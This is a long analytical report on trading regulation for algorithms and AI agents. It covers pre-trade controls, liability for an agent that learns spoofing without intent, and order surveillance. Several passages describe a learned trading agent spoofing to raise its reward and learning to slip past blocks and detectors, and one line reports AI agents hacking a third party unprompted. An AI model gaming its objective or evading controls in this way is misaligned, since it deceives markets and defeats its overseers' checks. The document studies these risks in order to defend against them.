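Comparisons within one experiment are more informative than violation rates alone. Onyame and colleagues kept the scenario the same when they replaced a single agent with a team, and Luo and colleagues kept the orders the same when they added a trader's explanation. Some prompts that led to more violations are also ordinary. A Robinhood customer may well tell an agent to trade aggressively or to make as much money as possible, and is unlikely to add a reminder about securities law.

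## What do firms' pre-trade controls stop, and what passes through them?

In the ReguSim experiment, a separate program checked every order from a language model and blocked those that broke a market rule. Real trading firms have to run similar checks, called pre-trade controls, between their trading programs and the exchange. These controls work well against orders that are far too large or badly priced, but they do little against manipulation, because each order in a manipulative sequence can look normal by itself.

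### The rules behind the checks

In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight later broke. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, sometimes without anyone checking them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* cites an estimate that this unchecked, or "naked", access made up 38% of US share trading. It also describes a hypothetical faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the algorithm would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

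The rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed a credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must also review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, which the UK kept as domestic law after leaving the EU. It covers more stages of an algorithm's use than the American rule does. Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market and have a designated person approve it. While the algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Once a year, the firm must assess its own compliance and test whether its systems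 can handle twice their recent peak in messages and trades.

In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed rules for US futures trading, called Regulation Automated Trading. The rules would have made firms that trade by algorithm with their own money register with the CFTC, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020). They would also have required controls at several points on an order's path. In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal and 4–1 to propose three principles for exchanges instead, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020).

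The CFTC's final *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The CFTC argued that prescriptive rules would not be flexible enough for different markets. The campaign group Better Markets replied that the principles were too imprecise to enforce, and other critics said that exchanges' incentives differ from those of a public regulator.

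The principles also address market disruption rather than manipulation. The CFTC describes a disruption as something that significantly interferes with the exchange or with other people's ability to trade. A program that uses spoofing to raise the price by one step while everyone else keeps trading would hardly qualify, although the ban on spoofing still applies to it.

### One order on its way to the exchange

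In the market-making case, a program that owned 100 shares bid for 5,000 more at €9.99, which led other traders to raise their prices. Four seconds later it sold its 100 shares at €10.04 and cancelled the large bid. The table shows how each check would apply to the large bid, using invented limits.

| Check | Data it uses | Limit | The large bid | Named in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The order's price and a recent market price | Within 5% of €10.01 | €9.99 | SEC rule, RTS 6 |
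| Maximum size | Number of shares | 10,000 | 5,000 | SEC rule, RTS 6 |
| Maximum value | Number of shares times price | €250,000 | €49,950 | RTS 6 |
| Credit or capital limit | Holdings and open orders | €1 million | About €51,000 with the shares already held | SEC rule, RTS 6 |
| Duplicate-order check | Recent orders from the same program | Three identical orders a second | One | SEC rule |
| Message limit | Orders, changes and cancellations sent | 100 a second | One | RTS 6 |
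| Execution throttle | How often the strategy has run | 5,000 times a day | First run | RTS 6 |
| Self-trade prevention | The firm's own offers | None at or below the bid | Its own offer is at €10.04 | Neither |

The bid passes every check, including those that enforce legal rules with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether trading in the share has been halted or whether the firm may trade it at all.

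Price and size limits mostly catch slips and faults, such as the SEC's example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2.00 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. If a program splits a large order into small ones, each piece may be within the limits even if the whole order exceeds them. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order, each piece, and the running total of the pieces. A limit on the whole order would have helped at Citigroup, and a running total would have helped at Knight.

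The credit limit leaves room for spoofing. The SEC wanted open orders to count towards the limit because a fast program can send many before the first one trades, but lets firms discount orders that are unlikely to trade. If a firm's model gives the large bid a 1% chance of trading, the bid uses only about €500 of the limit. The discount makes sense for honest market makers, who cancel most of their orders, but it also means that false orders use little of the limit. Only 0.08% of Coscia's large orders on the CME traded, so a model based on that record would have counted $50 million of them as $40,000.

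The duplicate check and the execution throttle would both restrain a program stuck in a loop. After a set number of runs, the throttle switches the strategy off until a designated employee turns it back on. But a market maker sends similar orders all day, so its limits have to be generous. The SEC accepts that the duplicate check may be looser for a high-frequency trader than for small investors.

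Self-trade prevention blocks or cancels an order that would trade with another order from the same firm. Neither the SEC rule nor RTS 6's list of pre-trade controls mentions it, but the CFTC describes it as a tool that exchanges and traders already use.

The exchange then runs its own checks. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires UK trading venues to have price collars and limits on value and size. These limits have to be high enough for the largest legitimate traders' orders. Sarao's manual spoof orders were for 2,000 contracts, the most the exchange allowed.

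If something still goes wrong, the firm can use a kill switch. RTS 6 requires it to be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately, and to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each. But someone needs a reason to use the switch, and a real-time alert may come too late, because the rule allows five seconds for it and the program in the example finishes after four.

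### Why the whole sequence passes

The order to sell 100 shares at €10.04 passes the same checks. The cancellation passes too, because cancelling a bid reduces what the firm could lose. All three messages therefore pass the firm's controls, even though together they amount to spoofing.

A more ambitious control could examine the sequence of orders, as Byrd's detector did in simulation, but the pattern is complete only when the program cancels its large bid. When that bid arrives, the program has not yet cancelled anything, and when the sell order arrives, the program has orders on both sides of the book, like any market maker. Blocking the cancellation would be risky because the same block would stop an honest market maker from withdrawing a bid when bad news breaks.

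The control could let the first few sequences finish and then block the next large bid. This would limit the damage, but someone would have to decide how many cancellations are suspicious, and that number differs for every strategy.

US law lets brokers look for manipulation and fraud after a trade, and they need not do so immediately. The SEC requires a check before the order only for rules that a firm can't effectively obey later, such as trading halts and the duty to find shares to borrow before selling short. Surveillance staff must still receive reports of executed trades immediately. In the example, those reports would show the sale of 100 shares but not the bid for 5,000, because it never traded.

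RTS 6 is stricter here because it requires a firm's surveillance to cover all its orders as well as its trades. But alerts may come as late as the start of the next trading day if the system is automatic, or the end of that next day if it is partly manual. If the program repeated its sequence once a minute through an 8.5-hour trading session, it could finish 510 sequences before the first alert was due.

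### What supervisors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Compliance was weaker. Some staff understood the controls poorly, and some had too little technical knowledge to challenge how an algorithm traded.

The finding most relevant to manipulation is that some firms tested mainly whether an algorithm worked, and considered conduct risks more thoroughly in surveillance after the trades. The FCA told firms to consider conduct risks throughout development and testing. Some firms had also not invested enough in their surveillance systems, and some left a large volume of alerts to a few people. The review does not give the number of firms with each weakness. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response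 to an information request, disclosed that the FCA had used attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm, to secure improvements at two of the ten firms.

Even a firm that looked for manipulation during testing might miss manipulation that its algorithm had learned. Firms in the review stress-tested their algorithms on invented scenarios, past periods of market turmoil, or both. A replay of past trading would not reveal that a false bid raises prices. A tester who looked at the orders could still notice a program that keeps placing large bids and cancelling them.

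ESMA's briefing draws on a 2024 review by European supervisors, which followed a flash crash in Nordic markets two years earlier. The review found that most firms had built in pre-trade controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. The resulting non-binding guidance advises that traders should never be able to override a hard block by themselves, even by splitting the order into smaller pieces. To dismiss a soft block, a trader should have to take an active step, such as re-entering the order's details. At Citigroup, the trader had dismissed hundreds of warnings without scrolling down to read them.

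ESMA's briefing also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change in what an algorithm does, without anyone having tested the result. It recommends that firms consider testing again after retraining a machine learning component. This is good advice for the market maker whose engineers raised one setting and later another until it spoofed, because each adjustment might have been too small to require a new test.

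Still, ESMA says pre-trade controls are meant to prevent erroneous orders and malfunctions that could cause disorder. A manipulative strategy that an algorithm has learned, and that earns money in a calm market, is neither an erroneous order nor a malfunction of this kind. In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* likewise leaves manipulative patterns to supervisory reviews.

### Four ways to impose a rule on a trading program

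A firm that wants its program to obey the ban on spoofing can take away the actions that spoofing needs. If the program cannot bid for more than 500 shares, it cannot place the bid for 5,000. ESMA similarly suggests writing hard limits into the algorithm where possible. Byrd's restricted learner could not place waiting orders, so it never spoofed, but it made less than 1% of the unconstrained learner's profit. Much of the difference came from misleading others, and a firm should not count the loss of that profit as a cost of the restriction.

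The main drawback of restricting how a program places and cancels orders is that it also prevents honest uses. If a firm makes every order stay in the book for at least five seconds, its program can't withdraw a new bid as soon as bad news breaks. The restrictions may also fail to stop false orders. A program could get around a size limit by splitting its order, since ten bids of 500 shares look much like one bid of 5,000. A minimum time would not have stopped the block of false orders that Sarao left in the book for almost an hour and a half on 10 March 2014.

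The trading program can propose any order, and a separate program blocks those that break the rules. The firm can therefore tighten a limit without rebuilding or retraining the trading program. A block can also stop a legitimate order when the firm needs it most, such as when it has to sell quickly in a falling market. RTS 6 lets a firm release a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only after the risk team has verified it and a designated person has authorized it.

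An agent can also learn to work around a block. If it trains with a limit of 3,000 shares in place, a bid for 5,000 earns nothing, but a bid for 3,000 may still raise the price. Training would then favour the largest false bid that gets through, or several smaller ones. ESMA worries about traders who slice their orders to avoid a block, and an agent could learn to do the same without any information about why the block exists.

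A firm can also penalize suspicious patterns during training. On the earlier scoring, an honest round trip was worth 1 and the one with the large bid was worth 3.6, so spoofing gained $g=2.6$. If a detector recognizes a share $d$ of spoofing sequences and the program loses $p$ points each time, the penalty removes the gain only if

$$p\,d>g, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{g}{d}.$$

A detector that catches a quarter of the sequences needs a penalty of more than 10.4 points. If it also wrongly flags 1% of honest round trips, each of those loses about 0.1 points on average, a tenth of its value. (The true penalty would have to be higher, because the spoofing sequence is also quicker and the program can repeat it more often.)

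This calculation assumes that the program keeps spoofing in the same way. A learner can instead move towards sequences that the detector misses, where $d$ is close to zero and no penalty is large enough. Byrd's guided agents had low detector scores, but other traders lost far more to them than to the restricted learner.

The last approach narrows what the objective counts. In the benchmark example, pushing up the price no longer improved the program's score once the firm counted only trades by the program's own desk. The drawback is poorer coordination, since a program that doesn't account for the firm's other holdings may buy shares that another desk is selling, and both desks pay trading costs.

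Separating the desks doesn't remove the incentive to place the bid for 5,000 shares, because that profit arises in the program's own account. To remove it, the firm would have to value the sale at the price the shares would have sold for without the large bid. If that price was €10.02 instead of €10.04, the program's gain in wealth would fall from €4 to €2 and its score from 3.6 to 1.6. It would have scored the same by selling at €10.02 with no large bid, so it would have no reason to place one. But the firm would need to estimate a price that never existed, which is also the hard part of the dispute between SEBI and Jane Street.

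Where feasible, narrowing the objective has an advantage over the other approaches because it removes the reward for manipulation, while a block only makes the reward harder to reach. Narrowing the objective looks like the best of the four when the profit comes from another desk's holdings, as in manipulation of benchmarks and closing prices. For spoofing, a cap on the total size of a program's open orders is cruder but much easier to apply.

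A firm has less reason to adopt any of these measures if the manipulation makes it money. Neither the SEC rule nor RTS 6 restricts what a program's objective may include. Supervisors could at least ask firms about these objectives, since many firms in the FCA review kept inventories that described what each algorithm was supposed to do.

### Stopping the whole market

One firm's controls cannot deal with many firms' programs reacting the same way at once. The Bank of England has been studying this danger. In April 2026 it told Parliament that it was running simulations of AI risks, and it rejected a committee's charge that its approach was "wait-and-see" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

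In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, described experiments with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements that simulate trading agents to find out which design features lead to herding. The work can also explore remedies, such as including public policy aims in the agents' objectives. Another possible remedy is guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised these as possibilities to study and did not announce a rule.

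Breeden also said that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents, and that relying on a human to oversee everything they do would probably be unrealistic. Seers (2026) called the speech a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

Arithmetic supports her view of human approval. A person who spends ten seconds on each order can review 2,880 in an eight-hour day, while a program that changes one quote every second sends ten times as many. The reviewer would also see the orders one at a time, so the large bid at €9.99, which passes the automatic checks, would look ordinary to a person too. Human approval is more realistic for an agent that makes a few trades a week, or for decisions about which strategies a program may use.

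A market-wide kill switch could limit the damage from a crash, but it would be a poor remedy for most of the violations in the enforcement record. Spoofing that moves a price by one step would not trigger it, nor would tacit collusion that keeps profits slightly too high. The switch would also stop people who urgently need to sell or hedge against losses. To halt only the AI agents, the exchange would need to know which orders came from them. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm sent each order, but not to mark which algorithms use AI.

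*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, proposes that if AI agents depend on payment networks such as Visa and SWIFT, authorities could restrain an agent by withdrawing its access. Trading already has a similar control. Under RTS 6, a broker that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must be able to stop their orders and suspend the service. The broker can cut off one client without closing the market to everyone else, but it first has to notice that the client's orders form a pattern.

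## Who is liable when no one intended the violation?

Suppose a firm trains an agent to maximize profit minus an inventory penalty and lets it place and cancel orders freely. The agent learns the same sequence as in the market-making example: it buys 100 shares, bids for 5,000 more, sells the 100 at a better price and cancels the large bid. Nobody programmed this routine, and nobody notices it for a month. If the agent completes 510 sequences a day and each earns €2 more than honest trading would have, the firm gains an extra €21,420 over 21 trading days, which is easy to overlook in the monthly accounts.

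The firm's liability depends heavily on where the agent trades and which rule the authorities choose. Under US law, it depends mostly on what somebody intended, while the main European rule starts with the impression the orders give. Under supervision rules in both places, it depends on whether the firm was monitoring the agent.

### Intent and recklessness in US law

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, added three trading offences to the Commodity Exchange Act, each with a different mental element. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the regulator interprets them.

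Whether a firm can be liable without intent depends on the offence. The CFTC proposed to punish buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest bid regardless of intent, but this can't happen on an exchange that automatically matches orders at the best price. Disrupting trading in the closing period requires at least recklessness, which courts define as carelessness so extreme that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. For spoofing, the CFTC requires "some degree of intent" beyond recklessness. So a firm that recklessly let an agent disrupt the close could be liable, but recklessly letting an agent spoof outside the closing period would not amount to spoofing.

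A trader commits spoofing by placing an order while intending to cancel it. The Futures Industry Association wanted the CFTC to require an intent to manipulate as well, arguing that honest trading could otherwise be "objectively indistinguishable" from spoofing. The CFTC refused because the statute contains no such requirement, but it accepted that cancelling an order in good faith, as part of a real attempt to trade, is lawful. It also said that a single order can be enough for a violation.

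In a civil case, the CFTC has to show that the defendant more likely than not acted with intent. Criminal prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted knowingly, and each count carries up to ten years in prison, as Stephens, Fardon and colleagues (2019), lawyers at King & Spalding, explain in *"Spoofing": US Law and Enforcement*. They add that statistics on cancelled orders can't establish intent by themselves.

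No US statute bans spoofing in shares by name, so the SEC relies on broader provisions. One applies only to a series of transactions made for the purpose of inducing other people to trade. The general ban on securities fraud requires scienter (a culpable state of mind), but courts have accepted some forms of recklessness. In one decision that the CFTC cites, the defendant had to know of the danger of misleading investors, or the danger had to be so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it. The CFTC adopted a comparable anti-fraud rule for futures in 2011, so a reckless firm may be liable in either market.

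The brokerage industry's own rulebook comes closest to a US ban without intent. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-22* describes a rule, in force since December 2016, against a "frequent pattern or practice" with four elements:

1. A trader places several limit orders on one side of the market, at various prices.
2. Supply and demand for the security change.
3. The trader places at least one order on the other side, and it trades.
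4. The trader cancels the original orders.

The rule does not expressly require intent. Because an ordinary case can take several years, the rule also has a faster procedure. FINRA's chief executive can start proceedings for a permanent order to stop the conduct, a hearing generally follows within 15 days, and the panel must decide within ten days of receiving the transcript. The order can also require a broker to cut off a client. FINRA expects to use this procedure only in extreme cases, after trying to resolve the matter with the firm.

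### Article 12 and its defences

Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, bans orders that are likely to mislead others about supply, demand or price, or to hold a price at an artificial level. The ban does not mention the trader's intent. Other parts of the article do refer to knowledge. For example, spreading false information is manipulation only if the person knew or ought to have known that it was false. This suggests that the drafters deliberately left knowledge out of the rule on orders.

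The article also lists algorithmic and high-frequency strategies as possible means of manipulation. Their listed effects include sending misleading signals and making it harder for others to identify genuine orders.

A trader whose orders fall under the rule has only one defence. The trader must show both that there were legitimate reasons for the orders and that they conformed to an accepted market practice, meaning one that a regulator has formally recognized. An honest market maker seldom needs this defence, because it was willing to trade when it placed its bid. The bid therefore gave a true impression, even if the market maker withdrew it a second later.

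Purpose matters again when someone has to decide what counts as a legitimate reason. The FCA's *Manipulating transactions* lists an "actuating purpose" to induce others to trade or to move the price as a sign against the trader. Signs in the trader's favour include an earlier obligation to a third party and a transaction that exposes the trader to new market risk. The FCA adds that seeking the maximum profit is unlikely to be manipulation in itself. Leonard and colleagues point out that EU legislation supplementing the regulation describes spoofing as involving orders "with no intention to be executed".

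Urra and two colleagues brought a challenge over their bond futures trades, and the UK's Upper Tribunal has since ruled against them in *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez, Poojan Sheth, Diego Urra v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025). The tribunal considered whether their large orders gave a false signal, and whether the orders were part of an abusive scheme or a legitimate strategy. According to the FCA, all three are banned from financial services, and Urra was fined £223,400, Lopez Gonzalez £100,000 and Sheth £57,600. The ruling is much stronger evidence that Urra's trading was deliberate than the FCA's accusation alone.

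*Upper Tribunal turns trader in its latest landmark spoofing case*, by the law firm Linklaters, discusses Article 12 under the heading "It's all about intention". There was no direct evidence of a plan, but *Tribunal upholds spoofing decision despite no 'smoking gun'* concludes that trading patterns alone can be enough evidence in the UK. The authorities won by inferring intent from a trading pattern, even though the law doesn't require intent.

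That inference fails for a learned agent, so a French ruling is more useful here. In 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, confirmed that an energy trader's orders can be manipulation if they are likely to mislead, even without intent to manipulate. *Market manipulation prohibition under REMIT* summarizes the case, which involved the trading company Vitol. The ban in REMIT, the EU's law on energy trading, closely resembles Article 12, but a court applying Article 12 to shares might still decide differently.

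### A month that nobody noticed

Under the US spoofing ban, the firm in the example is probably not liable. The agent reliably cancels its large bids, but the authorities would have to show that a person intended the cancellations when the agent placed the bids. In Coscia's case, the court could rely on cancellation rules he had asked a programmer to write, whereas this firm asked only for a profitable market maker. Letting the agent trade unwatched was at worst reckless, and recklessness isn't enough for liability under the ban.

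An anti-fraud case is a little more promising, because the authorities could argue that the danger was obvious. FMSB and AFM have published warnings about agents that learn to spoof, and Byrd trained one in a simulator. If the firm's engineers had raised the risk and managers had ignored them, the argument would be fairly good. Without an internal warning, it would probably fail, because training an agent on profit is common and a court would hesitate to call it an extreme departure from ordinary care.

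FINRA's pattern rule refers to several orders at various prices, but the agent places one large bid at one price. If training had led it to place ten bids of 500 shares at ten prices instead, the same deception would fall under the rule. Whether the firm broke the rule would therefore depend on how the agent had learned to place its bids.

Article 12 fits the facts best. A bid for 5,000 shares gives the impression that somebody will buy 5,000 shares at that price. Investigators ask whether a human trader wanted the shares, but for an agent they could run the trained policy and record what it does with the bid. If it nearly always withdraws the bid once its own 100 shares are sold, and also whenever a seller comes close, the impression of demand was false, regardless of what anyone at the firm intended.

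The firm would reply that it was only seeking profit, which the FCA says is unlikely to be manipulation in itself. But the FCA was writing about people who deal at the times and in the sizes that suit them best, and neither a person nor the agent meant the large bid to result in a deal. The firm would also have to point to an accepted market practice, and no regulator is likely to have accepted this one. A civil finding against the firm therefore looks likely, though the tribunal's emphasis on intention leaves room for doubt. It is less clear who else would be responsible. When a company breaks Article 12, the EU version extends liability to the people who took part in deciding to carry out the activity, but the engineers decided to deploy an agent, not to place misleading bids.

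A criminal case in the UK would be much harder. According to the National Law Review, a prosecutor there has to prove some element of intent and an actual effect on the market.

The easiest case to bring is for failure to supervise, because the firm missed more than 10,000 spoofing sequences. Under RTS 6, a European firm's automatic surveillance should raise alerts by the start of the next trading day. In the United States, CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise diligently how their partners, officers, employees and agents handle trading accounts. "Agents" means people or companies acting for the firm and may not include software, but the staff who deployed the software are employees. Stephens and colleagues note that the CFTC can enforce this duty without proving any underlying violation, so it would not have to decide whether a program can spoof.

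Regulation 166.3 requires diligent supervision, so a firm with a sensible surveillance system could miss an unfamiliar pattern without breaching it. The rule also applies only to firms registered with the CFTC. The proposed Regulation Automated Trading would have required many firms that trade their own money to register, but the CFTC withdrew it in 2020. An unregistered firm whose agent learned to spoof in futures might therefore face neither a spoofing charge nor a charge under Regulation 166.3.

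### The engineer who noticed

Now suppose an engineer studies the agent's orders after the first five days, understands where the extra profit comes from, and leaves the agent running. It completes another 8,160 sequences before the month ends.

From then on, someone at the firm knows that the program will cancel every large bid it places, even though the engineer still hasn't written a spoofing routine or placed an order. Whether such knowledge amounts to intent depends on the definition. Stephens and colleagues find it somewhat unclear whether civil spoofing cases require specific intent, which they define as "subjective desire or knowledge that the prohibited result will occur". Under that definition, knowledge is enough. The engineer could reply that the agent might have filled some of the bids, but that reply would be weak if only one in a thousand traded.

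The discovery wouldn't make the first week's bids intentional. It also wouldn't automatically implicate everyone else, since Thakkar's trial showed how hard it can be to prove what each person understood. If the engineer told the head of trading only that the new agent was doing well, the head of trading still knew nothing about the bids.

| Rule | Is liability likely if nobody noticed? | Is it likely if the engineer noticed and left the agent running? |
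|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban, criminal | No | Possible for later orders, if prosecutors can prove what the engineer knew |
| US spoofing ban, civil | No | Yes, for later orders |
| US anti-fraud rules | Only if the firm was reckless | Yes, for later orders |
| FINRA's pattern rule | Only if the agent used several prices | Only if the agent used several prices |
| Article 12, civil | Yes, but untested | Yes |
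| UK criminal law | No | Possible |
| Supervision and control rules | Yes, where they apply | Yes, where they apply |

Under a rule based on intent, a firm that fears what it might find in its orders does better not to look, because looking is what makes it liable for spoofing. Supervision rules counter this by making ignorance a breach too, but the incentive not to look remains if the penalty for poor supervision is much lower than the penalty for spoofing.

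### Proposals for a law without a guilty mind

Lawyers worried about this problem before anyone had trained a spoofing agent. In *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2015), Scopino favoured a duty to supervise trading programs. The owner would be at fault for failing to control the program, regardless of the program's intent.

*The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav, 2016) is more pessimistic about finding any liability standard that works. Intent is a poor fit for programs that act in ways nobody planned. Negligence is hard to apply because even careful firms make small errors, which can spread quickly through connected markets. Strict liability, which requires no fault, could expose a firm to enormous claims for accidents it could not have foreseen. Yadav's argument is strongest for failures like Knight's. Spoofing by a learning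 agent is easier to foresee and its costs are usually smaller, so strict liability for the agent's profits would threaten firms less than strict liability for a crash.

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) focus on opaque models in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*. If the firm's own engineers can't explain why the agent placed an order, a regulator will struggle to prove intent, and perhaps also that the order caused a particular price movement. Opacity is less of an obstacle under Article 12, since investigators can observe how an agent treats its bids even if they can't explain why.

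Barr and colleagues propose defining manipulation by conduct, doing more to prevent it, and combining lighter sanctions with a lower burden of proof. FINRA's rule already works much this way. It describes a pattern of conduct without mentioning intent, and it leads quickly to an order to stop.

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, proposes that regulators develop the law through individual cases. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarizes his plan, in which financial firms would pay higher penalties for AI-related misconduct but receive leniency if they had tried to prevent it. A "culpability score", borrowed from US guidelines for sentencing companies, would rise with aggravating facts and fall with a good compliance programme. The score would distinguish a firm that tested its agent for spoofing but failed to detect it from a firm that never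 checked. Critics of regulation by enforcement object that firms can't tell in advance what is required, and that the same violation may cost one firm more than another. Lin accepts that regulators would need to publish clear guidance.

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, wants Congress to legislate promptly rather than leave US regulators to the kind of trial and error they went through with cryptocurrency, according to the firm's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026). It quotes his view that manipulation doctrine "has always been built around an actor whose intent is to mislead". After OpenAI's agents hacked a third party although no human had told them to, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* how regulators would respond to something similar in the securities markets, and whether there is a substitute for scienter if no person is behind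 a financial crime.

### Why honest traders need the intent test

The main objection to dropping the intent requirement is that honest trading produces records similar to those of violations. According to the law firm Milbank (2015), 90 percent or more of high-frequency bids end in cancellation.

Ordinary market making can contain all four elements of FINRA's pattern. Suppose a market maker bids at €10.00, €9.99 and €9.98 and offers shares at €10.02. Its bids add to the visible demand, someone buys at €10.02, and the price rises. The market maker then cancels its old bids and places new ones higher up. A busy market maker might repeat this sequence all day. FINRA presumably leaves such firms alone, but doing so requires judgment, much of it about what the orders were for.

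Even rare mistakes by a regulator could be expensive. Suppose an honest market maker earns €2 on a round trip and cancels 90% of its orders, or about 18 cancellations per round trip. If one honest cancellation in 100,000 led to a €50,000 fine, the expected cost would be 50 cents per cancellation, or €9 per round trip. The market maker would have to stop trading or quote a much wider spread to the customers the rule was meant to protect.

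Lighter sanctions, as Barr and colleagues suggest, would help here. A €5,000 fine would cut the expected cost to 90 cents per round trip, but it would make spoofing cheaper. The firm in the example gained €21,420 in a month. If it had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, spoofing would be unprofitable on average only if the penalty exceeded €214,200. Lighter sanctions can therefore deter firms only if regulators catch most violations, or if firms prevent them before they earn much.

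For learning agents, a regulator might replace the test of intent with a test of how an order affects the agent's score. An order that makes money only when it is visible and unfilled works as a spoof, whether or not anyone meant it to. A genuine bid makes money when someone trades with it, and would still make some if other traders couldn't see it. The bid for 5,000 shares makes money only because other traders see it. If the firm reran the agent with that bid hidden, the agent's 100 shares would sell for €10.02 instead of €10.04, and the bid would serve no purpose.

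Such a test would protect market makers better than a count of cancellations. However, it would need a live trial or a simulator in which other traders respond, and the two sides would argue about whether the simulator was realistic. Because the test doesn't establish blame, its result would be a reasonable basis for making a firm stop the agent and give up the profit, but a poor reason to send anyone to prison. Investigators could apply it only to the version of the agent that placed the orders, so firms that retrain their agents every night would have to keep the old versions.

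## What can regulators detect, and what does the enforcement record miss?

Surveillance, the search of order and trade records for signs of misconduct, can reveal a deceptive pattern whether or not a person intended it. An agent that learned to spoof is therefore in principle as visible as Coscia's programs were. But several people have to act on a pattern before it becomes a public case, and by then the record may no longer show that the violation came from optimization.

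### Tying orders to traders

American regulators can search orders for shares and listed options in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that tracks each order from its creation, through any changes, to its execution or cancellation. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) traces the database to a 2012 rule, and the exchanges reported it complete only in July 2024. It recorded 154 trillion events that year, about ten times the number anticipated in the original plan.

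Suppose a fund sends an order to one broker, which passes it to a second broker, which sends it to an exchange. The two brokers and the exchange each give the order their own identifier and report what they did with it. Software then links the identifiers and assigns one number to the order's whole history. A separate customer number lets investigators follow a customer across brokers and accounts.

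In January 2026 the SEC let the exchanges remove names, addresses and other personal details from the CAT, so investigators who have a customer number now have to ask brokers who the customer is. An older system for requesting data from brokers still supplies names, but it covers only completed trades. In the case of the agent that bid for 5,000 shares in order to sell 100, the older system would show the sale but not the bid.

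The database is also the subject of a political fight over cost and privacy. Its original 2025 budget was more than $248 million, compared with a 2016 estimate of about $56 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved cuts to data retention and to some processing and reporting duties, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). The shorter retention period affects slow investigations most.

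On 20 November the SEC proposed to run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database itself and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same information. The American Securities Association, which had called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", welcomed the plan. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

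The SEC's proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two compliant firms' clocks could therefore differ by as much as 100 milliseconds. A quarter of Virtu's orders in Paris lasted less than 10 milliseconds. If a trader placed a false bid through one broker and sold through another 60 milliseconds later, the brokers' records could put the sale first, and the bid would no longer seem to have helped the sale. The exchange's own timestamps would show which order came first if both went to the same exchange, but not if they went to different ones.

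### Who looks for the pattern?

The CAT does not cover futures, which Coscia and Sarao traded. CFTC chairman Michael Selig told Congress that exchanges are the "first line of defence" in futures markets and the CFTC is the second, FIA reported. Exchanges monitor trading on their own markets, and the CFTC reviews their work and does some surveillance itself.

A member of Congress told Selig that the CFTC's staff had fallen by 20% since the end of fiscal 2024, and Selig replied that the agency was running more efficiently than ever, according to FedScoop. *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (Garrett, 2026) reports that enforcement actions have also dropped steeply. The smaller staff is an obvious possible explanation for the drop, though less misconduct could in theory also explain it.

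In May 2025 the CFTC also moved its market surveillance branch from the enforcement division back to the division that oversees markets, according to Paul Weiss. Analysts who find something suspicious in the data must therefore persuade colleagues in another division to investigate. *What The Heck Is Going On At The CFTC?* (Gouker, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that analysts recently referred suspiciously timed oil trades to enforcement and staff were then told to retract the analysis. The suspected offence was insider trading, and nothing in the report suggests that an algorithm was to blame, but regulators can evidently detect a suspicious pattern without it becoming a case.

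European law gives firms a larger part in detection. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, trading venues and firms that arrange or execute trades must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) as soon as they reasonably suspect manipulation or insider dealing. The duty covers attempts and orders that never traded, so a cancelled bid can require a report. A firm that trades with its own money may have to report its own agent. It has little incentive to do so diligently, which makes the exchange's separate monitoring more important.

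### From one alert to a case

Surveillance software mostly searches for known patterns. A simple spoofing alert might flag a trader who places an order at least four times as large as their order on the other side of the book, trades on the smaller order, and cancels the larger one within ten seconds.

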